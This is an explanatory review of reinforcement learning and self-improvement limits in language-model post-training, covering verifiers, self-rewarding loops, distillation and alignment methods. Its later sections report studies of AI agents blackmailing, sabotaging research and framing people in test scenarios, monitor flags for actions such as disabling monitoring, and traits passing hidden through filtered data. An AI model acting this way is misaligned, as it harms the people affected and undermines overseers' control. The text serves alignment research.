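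The trained model solved 64% of the two-function test problems and 27% of those with three functions. Rejection sampling fine-tuning on the same two-function problems reached 15% and 2.6%. Reinforcement learning on single functions left accuracy near zero on three-function problems. On five-function problems, the full method's lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one sample to about 25 points with roughly a thousand, whereas the curves in the previous section crossed.

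Before this training, the model usually failed because it ignored one of the functions or misread how they were nested. Afterwards, most of its errors came from applying a single function incorrectly. The improvement also carried over to Countdown, but only if the model had already learned the basic skills for that puzzle. In that case, accuracy on three-number puzzles rose from about 17% to 35%.

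These results are consistent with Qu's because the starting model in Yuan and colleagues' experiment already had a high pass@k on two-function problems, so reinforcement learning had successes to reward. Training on those problems then helped the model with longer combinations that it had rarely or never solved before.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write a program that turns one colored grid into another, given three examples of the change. The programs in the training data each used a single operation. On 500 tasks that needed two operations, the fine-tuned model produced no correct program in 512 samples per task. Four different GRPO setups then brought pass@64 to at most 1%. Rewards for partly correct programs didn't fix this in separate runs that started from a better model.

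Ma and Anand's task was also harder to explore. Yuan and colleagues' prompts name the functions and give their order, while Ma and Anand's model has to choose from 119 operations. These can form over 14,000 ordered pairs, although the rules of the programming language exclude some.

Adding 100 worked two-operation programs to the fine-tuning data raised pass@64 to about 18%, and adding 250 raised it to 34%. Reinforcement learning on the model trained with 100 programs added only 2 points at $k = 64$ and made no detectable difference at $k = 512$. The examples also had to require both operations. For instance, flipping a grid horizontally and then vertically is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, which is a single operation in this language. A hundred examples with shortcuts like this left pass@64 at 1% or below.

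Two other experiments support the idea that models need some examples that combine skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from two-part arithmetic problems to ones with three to five parts, but only if its fine-tuning data had included two-part problems. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained directly with reinforcement learning on problems with four string functions stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised training on combinations raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning after that raised it to about 50%.

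The same difficulty appears in ordinary mathematics. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on pairs of separate skills. Accuracy often exceeded 69% on each skill, but the gains seldom carried over to problems that needed both.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | Works only if |
|---|---|---|
| More samples | $1/p$ samples per success | $p$ isn't too small and the verifier is accurate |
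| Easier problems first | Finding or building suitable problems | What the model learns carries over to harder ones |
| Prompts for other strategies | A few samples per strategy | The model can already carry out a strategy that works |
| Hints or partial solutions | A reference solution for each problem | The model learns to manage without them |
| Worked examples | Writing and checking the solutions | They require the missing skill |
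| Distillation | Many samples from a stronger model | The stronger model can solve the problems |

The simplest remedy is to draw more samples, which is reasonable when the probability $p$ that a sample is correct is around 1 in 1,000. When $p$ is 1 in 100,000, even a fairly accurate verifier would probably accept far more incorrect samples than correct ones.

Starting with easier problems can take little extra work, because developers can often build them from existing ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two mathematics problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Including these pairs in reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 46% to 74%. The model trained without the pairs could already solve nearly half of those problems, so this wasn't a case where no sample was correct. In a more difficult case, Ma and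 Anand took a model fine-tuned on two-operation programs and applied reinforcement learning to three-operation tasks, but its pass@64 on those tasks didn't improve.

In *ReSI-Math*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on three problems, one after another, each time choosing a problem that the current model solved only sometimes. In a pool of 28 problems, the number with no correct answer in 16 samples fell from 18 to 12. Some of that drop may be luck, since a problem with $p = 5\%$ has no correct answer in 16 samples 44% of the time. They also had the model combine pairs of its earlier attempts into new ones. When exactly one attempt in the pair was correct, 44% of the new attempts were correct, but a problem with no correct sample has no such pair. Two wrong attempts can sometimes produce a correct one, so the method is worth trying on a small set of problems.

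Prompting for different strategies helps when the model keeps repeating an approach that doesn't work. Cui, Long and colleagues grouped a model's solutions by approach and wrote an instruction for each of five approaches. During training, they drew two samples with each instruction and two without any. They then drew about ten more samples from the prompts most likely to produce both correct and incorrect answers. When an instruction led to a correct solution, the update made the model more likely to produce that solution without the instruction.

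The method solved 26% of the problems that the base model had failed in all 16 samples, compared with 17% for GRPO and 19% for five randomly chosen instructions. These are useful gains for the same sampling budget, but many of the problems may not have been far beyond the base model's reach. Failing 16 times is compatible with a per-sample success probability as high as 17%.

Giving the model part of a solution can shorten the search much more. If each of 200 steps succeeds 95% of the time, a complete solution takes about 28,500 attempts on average. If the model is given the first 100 steps, it needs about 170 attempts to finish. Once it can do that reliably, training can supply fewer steps. Revealing only the final answer is riskier because the model can work backwards from it, as it can with the hints in STaR.

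In a comparison by Cui, Long and colleagues on mathematics benchmarks, GRPO averaged 34.6%, three methods that use hints or expert solutions averaged 34.9% to 35.7%, and the team's own method averaged 36.9%. These averages come mostly from problems the model could already sometimes solve, so they don't measure how well hints work when every sample fails.

### Distillation and the problems that base models miss

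Worked examples and distillation don't depend on the model finding a solution first. Reinforcement learning on one problem follows the gradient $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, where $p$ is the probability that a sample is correct. When $p$ is one in a million, the expected update is a million times smaller than $\nabla \log p$. Supervised training on a supplied solution $y$ follows $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$, which has no factor of $p$, so it can raise the probability of a solution that the model would almost never sample.

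To build the MATH-Beyond benchmark, Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with about 54,000 mathematics problems, removed those with answers that are hard to grade, and kept difficult ones for which o4-mini-high or GPT-5 Mini reproduced the reference answer within two attempts. They then drew 1,024 samples per problem from each of a range of open models with up to 8 billion parameters. On each of 181 problems, at least one model produced no correct sample, and on 41 of these, all eleven base models produced none. Most of the problems aren't especially hard for people, with a median difficulty rating of 4 out of 10.

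For each starting model, the table shows how many of the problems it had missed its trained versions could solve in 1,024 samples.

| Starting model | Training | Problems missed | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | Reinforcement learning, three versions | 115 | 6, 9 and 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Distillation | 112 | 66 |
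| Qwen3-8B-Base | Distillation | 116 | 77 |

The distilled models solved 59% and 66% of the problems that their base models had missed, compared with 5% to 21% for the models trained with reinforcement learning. The comparison is biased toward distillation because, judging by their names, the models trained with reinforcement learning had already been distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The problems they still missed were ones that distillation hadn't taught them to solve, whereas the Qwen3 base models hadn't yet been distilled. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that the amount and type of training data also differed.

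Some of the smallest gains may also be due to luck, since even an unchanged model can solve a few problems it missed the first time when given a second batch of samples. Luck is much less likely to explain 66 or 77 newly solved problems.

Distillation is therefore the best-supported way to add coverage at scale, provided a stronger model can solve the problems. If no available model can solve a problem, developers have to get worked examples or partial solutions from people or programs, or find easier problems that lead up to it.

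## Letting the model score its own outputs

Every method so far has relied on something outside the model to tell good samples from bad ones, such as an answer key, a proof checker or a stronger model. Without these, a model can still score its own samples and train on the ones that score well. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) points out that this can't create information the model doesn't already have. It can help only if the model recognizes good responses more reliably than it produces them.

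### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage as the generation-verification gap. The model $f$ scores its own samples, and a filter keeps the ones with high scores. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the kept samples and all the samples:

$$\text{gap}(f) = J(f_{\text{kept}}) - J(f),$$

where $J$ is average accuracy. If 40% of all samples and 55% of the kept ones are correct, the gap is 15 points. The relative gap divides each prompt's gap by the room left for improvement, which is 60 points here.

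Measuring the gap before any training avoids the common mistake of confusing it with other gains from training. In one experiment, a fine-tuned model was more accurate than the filtered samples it had learned from, because it had also learned the answer format.

Song and colleagues drew 128 samples per question from base models of the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On grade-school and competition mathematics, the smallest models showed no gap with nearly every method of asking for a verdict. Larger models showed a gap when they reasoned before giving a score, and the relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in pre-training. A stronger verifier widened the gap, while a stronger generator narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to spot.

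The gap nearly vanished on factual questions, where the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly and filtering improved this by less than a point. A model that can't produce the correct answer to a factual question usually can't identify it either. Sudoku solutions are easy to check in principle, but filtering helps only if the model can carry out the check. On 4-by-4 puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% but did not improve versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

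In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used a model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward in reinforcement learning on Countdown puzzles. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200 as the model began to exploit them, but then recovered, and true accuracy kept rising. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just above 60% accuracy to over 80%. Countdown is a favorable case because checking a solution takes one line of arithmetic.

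### How rarity defeats an imperfect judge

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct samples and 10% of incorrect ones. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that a sample is correct by nine, by the odds rule from the section on verifiers. Most accepted samples are therefore correct when the success probability $p$ is high, but not when it is low.

| Success probability | Correct samples accepted per 1,000 drawn | Incorrect samples accepted per 1,000 drawn | Share of accepted samples that are correct |
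|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 0.01 | 9 | 99 | 8.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 99.9 | 0.9% |

The judge is equally good in every row. To produce a set that is 90% correct, it could accept at most about 0.5% of the incorrect samples at $p = 0.05$ and 0.01% at $p = 0.001$.

A set that is 32% correct is still much better than the original 5%, but more rounds improve it further only if the judge doesn't accept the same mistakes every time. If the judge's errors were independent in every round, and each new model matched its training set, accuracy would go from 5% to 32%, 81% and 97%. If the judge keeps accepting the same mistakes, it will accept every response left after the first round, so the gap is zero and accuracy stays at 32%.

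Real judges seem closer to the second case. Song and colleagues repeated the loop on grade-school mathematics, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. Song and colleagues suggest this happened because the models failed to recognize rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

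Combining judges helps if they make different mistakes. For the largest Qwen-2 model, keeping only the samples that passed all three methods of asking for a verdict raised the gap to 3.7 points, from 2.5 with the best single method. A second model may be a less independent judge than it seems. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that model judges can favor models similar to themselves.

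### Sharpening towards the likeliest response

A model can also score its samples without being prompted to judge them. Huang and colleagues study the simplest such score, the log-probability the base model assigns to the whole response. Training then sharpens the model, shifting probability towards its most likely response, $y^\star$.

Choosing the most likely token at every step doesn't always find $y^\star$. Suppose a response starts with A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and that ten equally likely endings can follow A but only one can follow B. The token-by-token method starts with A and produces a response with probability 6%, missing the one that starts with B, which has probability 40%. Once training raises the probability of $y^\star$ above one half, the token-by-token method always finds it.

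One way to sharpen is to draw $N$ samples per prompt, keep the likeliest and fine-tune on it. The cost depends on the coverage coefficient

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right].$$

This has the same form as the response coverage $C$ from the first section, but it measures how rarely the model samples its own most likely response, whether or not that response is correct. The method needs roughly $C_{\text{cov}}/\varepsilon$ samples per prompt, and a total proportional to $C_{\text{cov}}/\varepsilon^2$, to succeed on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of prompts. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that only samples the base model and reads its probabilities can do much better with a fixed number of samples per prompt.

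With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, it takes about 50 samples per prompt if the most likely response has probability 40%, and about 570,000 if it has probability 3.5 in 100,000, like the 200-step solution in the first section. Adding an exploration bonus, as XPO does, can remove the dependence on $C_{\text{cov}}$ for some classes of model. This makes the most likely response easier to find but doesn't increase the chance that it is correct.

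### When the likeliest answer is right and when it is wrong

Consider two prompts, each with four possible responses that have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. On the first prompt, the 40% response is correct. On the second, the 30% response is. Reinforcement learning with the log-probability as the reward and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ has the optimum

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

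With $\beta = 1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. If the new model becomes the reference for the next round, the chance of a correct response changes as follows:

| Round | Likeliest response is correct | Second-likeliest response is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 53% | 30% |
| 2 | 72% | 23% |
| 3 | 91% | 9% |
| 4 | 99% | 1% |

Average accuracy over the two prompts rises from 35% to 50%, but average pass@10 falls from 98% to 55%, because the model now needs about 100 samples to find a correct response to the second prompt, up from about three. The scores don't reflect this decline, since the model becomes equally confident on both prompts.

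In Huang and colleagues' experiments, correct responses tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Choosing the most likely of 50 samples beat drawing one at random for every combination of model and task, but it didn't always beat token-by-token decoding. More samples sometimes made results worse, because short responses have higher probabilities and leave out useful reasoning. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini on the most likely samples raised its accuracy by 19% on MATH and 2% on GSM8K, relative to its accuracy with token-by-token decoding before training. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they may overstate the improvement.

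### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. found the same amplification on individual problems. They trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding confidence. On 22 of them, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial answer, right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

On a set of about 17,000 problems, rewarding agreement with the majority vote at first raised accuracy as fast as rewarding agreement with the true answers. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, and rewarding low entropy led to repetition.

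The early gains don't require correct training answers. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the majority vote was almost always wrong, and training on them still improved scores on two competition benchmarks. Sharpening seems to carry over to other problems, where the most likely answer may be right.

Small training sets were also safer. In runs of 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more collapsed. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this by a race. Each problem moves towards its own majority answer, at a speed proportional to $1/N$ for $N$ problems. Meanwhile a bias that all problems share, such as a preference for one particular answer, gathers signal from all of them and grows at a speed that doesn't depend on $N$. With many problems, the shared bias wins before the individual answers have settled. The critical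 number is about

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G},$$

where $\delta$ is the initial size of the shared bias, $\lambda$ is the strength of its influence on each problem, and $G$ is larger when the model starts out less certain. In a small transformer, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory predicted which runs were at greater risk, but it underestimated how often they would collapse. Verified loops can collapse too, as an earlier section described, but there the verifier's reward falls along with accuracy.

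### The self-rewarding loop

For open-ended requests, where responses have no final answer to compare, the model can act as a judge. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built a loop around this with Llama 2 70B:

1. Fine-tune the model on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of judging, selected for agreement with human rankings.
2. Have a separate, fixed model write new prompts.
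3. Draw four responses to each prompt from the model in training.
4. Have the same model score each response out of 5 three times, and average the scores.
5. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, train with DPO, and repeat with the updated model.

The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.9% after the first step, 15.4% after one round of DPO and 20.4% after two. The model also became better at judging responses, as measured by agreement with human rankings. But it didn't improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

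The experiment used some outside information. People wrote the seed data, and Claude 2, another company's model, helped determine when to stop training. The win rates are also not corrected for response length, and Song and colleagues warn that this can make improvements look larger than they are.

### Why the training signal fades

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the loop for four rounds with Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs. The difference in score between chosen and rejected responses shrank by a factor of nine, and the model's internal representations of the two became more similar. The same model generates both responses, so as it improves, the rejected responses improve along with the chosen ones.

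This weakens DPO because the gradient for a pair is proportional to

$$\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x),$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. If the two responses are nearly the same, the terms nearly cancel. A fading signal would be harmless if the model had nothing left to learn, but the results of the proposed repair suggest that it did.

The fix widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses by making the rejected one worse and the chosen one better. For each prompt, the current model and the initial model write seven responses each, and the current model scores them all. The lowest-scoring response, often one from the initial model, becomes the rejected one. Training with DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses. If the best of them scores higher than the current choice, it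 becomes the chosen response, and the current model trains on the new pairs. After two rounds, the model had a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding with a similar amount of computation.

Two other fixes try to improve the model's judgment. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge individual reasoning steps, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains the model so that its different ways of scoring a response agree. All three fixes still depend on the model's own judgment, and neither a stronger contrast nor more consistent scores can correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

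### What the 2026 guarantees cover

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding can succeed from a poor start. Their reward is the model's own log-probability, not a judge's score. After $T$ rounds with $n$ examples each, the share of prompts on which the model gives its likeliest response a probability of at most $1-\delta$ is, up to constants and logarithms, no more than

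$$\frac{1 + r^{\,T-1}\sqrt{c\,\kappa_0}}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt{nc}}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}.$$

Here $\kappa_0$ is the coverage coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ of the initial model, and the assumptions below define $c$ and $\gamma$. Because $r$ is less than 1, the second term in the numerator shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues interpret this as overcoming a poor initialization.

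The proof makes three assumptions:

- The class of models under consideration contains the ideal result of each update.
- The likeliest response has a probability of at least $c$ on every prompt and in every round.
- The likeliest response stays ahead of the runner-up by a margin $\gamma$ in log-probability, again on every prompt and in every round.

The second assumption, that the initial model gives the most likely response to every prompt a probability of at least $c$, removes much of the difficulty. It implies that $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, so the second term in the numerator is never larger than the first, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. For long responses, $c$ may be so small that the bound is vacuous.

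The larger limitation is that Fu and colleagues call the model's most likely response "optimal", so the theorem guarantees that the model becomes confident but not that it is correct. In the second of the two cases above, the model ends up assigning 99% probability to a wrong answer, which counts as a success under this definition.

### Outside information that changes the result

A small set of true labels can show whether a score is misleading. Song and colleagues suggest weighting samples by $e^{\alpha s}$, where $s$ depends on the model's score, and using the labeled set to choose $\alpha$. If high scores go with wrong answers, the best $\alpha$ is negative, which reverses the ranking. This corrects errors that go in the same direction on most prompts, but it can't separate prompts where the most likely answer is right from those where it is wrong.

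That takes labels for individual prompts, and it matters which prompts are labeled. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models on mathematics with majority votes as the reference answers, then replaced some of the votes with true answers. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| True answers | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
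| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

CARE trains a small classifier to predict from the samples whether the majority answer is right. It keeps the majority answers that the classifier rates most likely to be right. For the remaining prompts, it requests true answers where a wrong majority vote would distort the update most, and drops the others. Labeling a random 20% of prompts leaves the wrong votes on the other 80% in place, and these cancel the benefit of the true labels. Training on the randomly labeled prompts alone worked better than adding the unlabeled prompts with their majority votes. Part of CARE's advantage therefore comes from discarding doubtful prompts, not just from choosing which ones to label.

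User complaints are a cheaper way to find out where a model fails. In a dataset of about 89,000 conversations, 12% contained signs of dissatisfaction and 5% signs of satisfaction. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on pairs of responses, in which the rejected response is one that a user complained about and the chosen response is a new one that the model writes after seeing the complaint. Two rounds raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on WildBench, a test built from real user requests, from 48.7 to 51.7. When both responses in each pair came from the current model, the score fell to 46.2. A complaint can identify a failure without supplying the right answer, and nobody checked that the new responses were correct.

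## What the limits mean for alignment methods

No program can check whether an assistant's refusal was justified or its advice was honest, so companies write a standard and have a model judge responses by it. Here a correct response is one that meets the standard, and $p$ is the chance that a single sample does. The earlier limits still apply. Training on a model's own samples can reinforce good conduct or penalize bad conduct only if that conduct appears in some of the samples.

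### How a written principle changes coverage

Many alignment methods deal with a shortage of good responses by changing the prompt. As an invented example, suppose a model trained only to be helpful is asked to help break into a neighbor's wifi. It declines and explains why in 0.1% of its responses, but in 30% if the prompt also contains a principle against helping people break the law.

| | Without the principle | With the principle |
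|---|---|---|
| Good responses | 0.1% | 30% |
| Chance of at least one in 4 samples | 0.4% | 76% |
| Share of accepted samples that are good | 0.9% | 79% |

The last row uses the judge from the previous section, which accepts 90% of good responses and 10% of bad ones. With the principle, good responses are no longer rare, so they are easier to find and the judge's approval is much stronger evidence that a response is good.

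The next step is to fine-tune the model on the request and the response, leaving out the principle. For a request $x$ and a principle $c$, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x,\, c)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The training loss is lowest when $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x, c)$, which means that the trained model responds to the request $x$ alone as the base model does when the prompt also includes the principle $c$. Researchers call this training method context distillation. It can make a rare response common, but only if the base model can write that response when given the principle. For example, a principle against dangerous medical advice won't help a model warn about a drug interaction it doesn't know about.

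### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used written principles to train an assistant at Anthropic without any human labels for harmful responses. The method has two stages, supervised fine-tuning (steps 1 to 4) and reinforcement learning (steps 5 and 6):

1. Give a harmful request to a model that human feedback has trained only to be helpful. Its first response is typically harmful.
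2. Pick one of 16 principles at random. Ask the model to criticize its response in light of the principle, then to rewrite it.
3. Repeat with newly drawn principles, for four revisions in all.
4. Fine-tune a pre-trained model on the requests and revised responses, mixed with ordinary helpful responses.
5. Sample two responses to each harmful request from the fine-tuned model, and ask another model which one better follows a randomly drawn principle.
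6. Train a reward model on these verdicts and on human labels for helpfulness, then use it for reinforcement learning.

In the supervised stage, the model itself writes the good response, using a different prompt. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones removed less. Many of the criticisms were inaccurate or overstated, and the largest models did almost as well when asked to rewrite the response without criticizing it first. Those models could apparently already write a harmless response and mainly needed to be told to.

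In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes both responses without seeing a principle, and the judge only chooses between them. With the invented numbers above, a pair would contain at least one good response 0.2% of the time before the supervised stage and 51% of the time after it. Bai and colleagues say the main purpose of the supervised stage was to reduce the need for exploration later. Using more principles made the revisions more varied, which also helps exploration, but didn't make them less harmful.

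Crowdworkers judged the final model less harmful than models trained on human labels, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison was somewhat biased toward the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) applies the same idea to models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. For each safety-related request, it then put the relevant policy text in the system prompt and sampled the model's reasoning and answer. It filtered the samples using a reward model that was given the policy, and fine-tuned the model on the remaining samples with the policy text removed. Finally, it applied reinforcement learning with the same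 reward model.

In deliberative alignment, the good response again comes from the model with the standard in its prompt. Constitutional AI trains only on the revised answer, while deliberative alignment also trains on reasoning that refers to the policy, so the model can learn what the policy requires and recall it later. OpenAI reported that its o1 model was better than GPT-4o at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

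A weaker model can also learn from a stronger one's policy-based reasoning, which makes the method a form of distillation. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses this approach and finds that larger teachers gave harmful responses to fewer of the training prompts. A small teacher's mistakes can therefore limit the quality of the data.

### What laboratories reported in 2026

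In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models and described how it uses the document in training. Claude writes conversations to which the constitution is relevant, writes responses that follow it, and ranks possible responses. Anthropic then trains future versions of Claude on this data. Current models therefore write the good responses and do much of the judging. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors. Anthropic warns that its models' conduct still differs from what it intends.

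Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured how much the source of the responses matters. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it worked as an agent and could reach its goal by committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of runs. They then fine-tuned it on different sets of model-written data.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior after training |
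|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Responses to similar scenarios, filtered for good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Same, but sampled with a principle in the prompt | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Same, without the final rewriting step | | 19% |

A model's samples can often contain the right action but rarely contain the most useful training examples. The untrained model already behaved well in 78% of test runs, and every filtered transcript from the similar scenarios showed Claude behaving well, with or without a principle in the prompt. But the ordinary samples seldom included explicit reasoning about why the alternative would be wrong. The most effective prompt, which asked the model to acknowledge uncertainty, work within established rules and leave the final decision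 to humans, produced transcripts with more of that reasoning.

To produce the advice data, Claude drafted each answer with a principle in the prompt, then revised the draft using the relevant part of the constitution, much as in Constitutional AI. Without that revision, nearly all the benefit disappeared.

Besides removing a principle, Kutasov and colleagues tried adding a prompt that told the model to stop at nothing. The prompt made misbehavior more common. But training on well-behaved responses with this prompt in front of them reduced misbehavior more than training on the same responses without it. This makes sense if the prompt makes well-behaved responses less likely, because each example would then change the model more.

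Another method changes the model's expectations before it learns to act as an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on model-written documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. The best version cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used these methods on every Claude model released since Opus 4.5. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 scored particularly high on adherence to the constitution and cooperated with misuse less than any other model it tested.

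OpenAI has published less about the source of its examples. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model on a large and varied set of examples that apply OpenAI's Model Spec, its written standard for model behavior, to realistic situations. In the section on this training, OpenAI doesn't state whether people or models wrote the responses.

### Traits that filtering misses

A filter can remove only what it can detect. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a teacher model a system prompt stating that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of numbers. A program discards any output that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers. A student, usually the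 same model without the prompt, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. Afterwards, it is more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal.

This is the same procedure as context distillation, which samples from a model with a prompt, removes the prompt and fine-tunes on the samples. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect as a form of distillation in which the student acquires a steering vector, a direction in its internal activations that pushes its behavior one way. A principle in the prompt can therefore affect more than the visible content of the responses. In the Claude experiments, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the written reasoning and how much from hidden traces of the principle. Those traces would have been welcome, but an unwanted trait in the teacher could spread in the same way.

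Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. It depended strongly on the settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small add-on to the model's weights, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student's rate of naming the wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the system prompt in the test matched the one in training, but only to 12.9% with no system prompt.

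Other experiments suggest that the problem isn't limited to numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), traits passed through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text despite aggressive filtering, though the effect was strong for only two of five traits. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained a series of models, each on the previous one's output. A trait that reached the first student faded only slowly in later ones. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's, which a test for the original trait would miss.

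A trait can spread even when the student trains only on its own outputs. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small student models write lists of numbers or invented words. A judge model that favored a particular animal scored the lists, and they used GRPO to train the student on those scores. They compared each student with one whose judge favored a different animal. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preferences moved detectably towards its own judge's animal.

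The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several of the 17 settings the student's sampled answers didn't measurably change. The reward was also unusual, because it was the probability the judge assigned to each list, not a rating of the list's quality. But the same method also transmitted a judge's preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and this affected what the students wrote. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family, which is a reason to include at least one judge from a different family.

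### What the judge can't see

A judge's ordinary mistakes are probably a bigger problem than hidden traits. Suppose 5% of a model's responses are openly harmful and another 1% are harmful in ways the judge misses, such as subtly misleading financial advice. After a filter removes every openly harmful response, 1.05% of the remaining responses are harmful. Filtering the next model's samples with the same judge won't lower that figure. Reinforcement learning with that judge rewards the misleading advice, and if the judge rates it as more persuasive than honest advice, training makes it more common.

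Kutasov and colleagues ran into this problem. Filtering transcripts with the reward model from Anthropic's regular training worked even worse than the filter that reduced misbehavior to 15%. They believe this reward model, like Claude, was poor at distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate behavior in such scenarios.

Too much training against a judge can also exaggerate the judge's preferences. Some of Bai and colleagues' models became overly harsh, or told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most hostile requests. Drawing on many principles made the reward model more robust, as did limiting the judge's confidence to 40–60% when it reasoned before choosing. These measures reduce the effect of noisy or overconfident judgments, but they don't help if the judge makes the same mistake under every principle.

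### Harmful outputs too rare to sample

If a model gives a harmful response once in a million samples, a test with 80,000 samples has only an 8% chance of finding one. A 95% chance requires about 3 million samples. At the same rate, 100 million responses to users would include about 100 harmful ones. If a test of 80,000 samples finds no harmful response, the $3/n$ upper bound on the rate is still about 1 in 27,000, or 3,750 per 100 million.

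OpenAI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra at work is one of the larger published tests. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff and had a monitor rate the model's actions from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, which covers actions that a user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73. Neither model received a flag at level 4, which means acting on a broader misaligned plan. Even if the monitor misses nothing, the absence of level 4 flags is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 18,000 for such actions.

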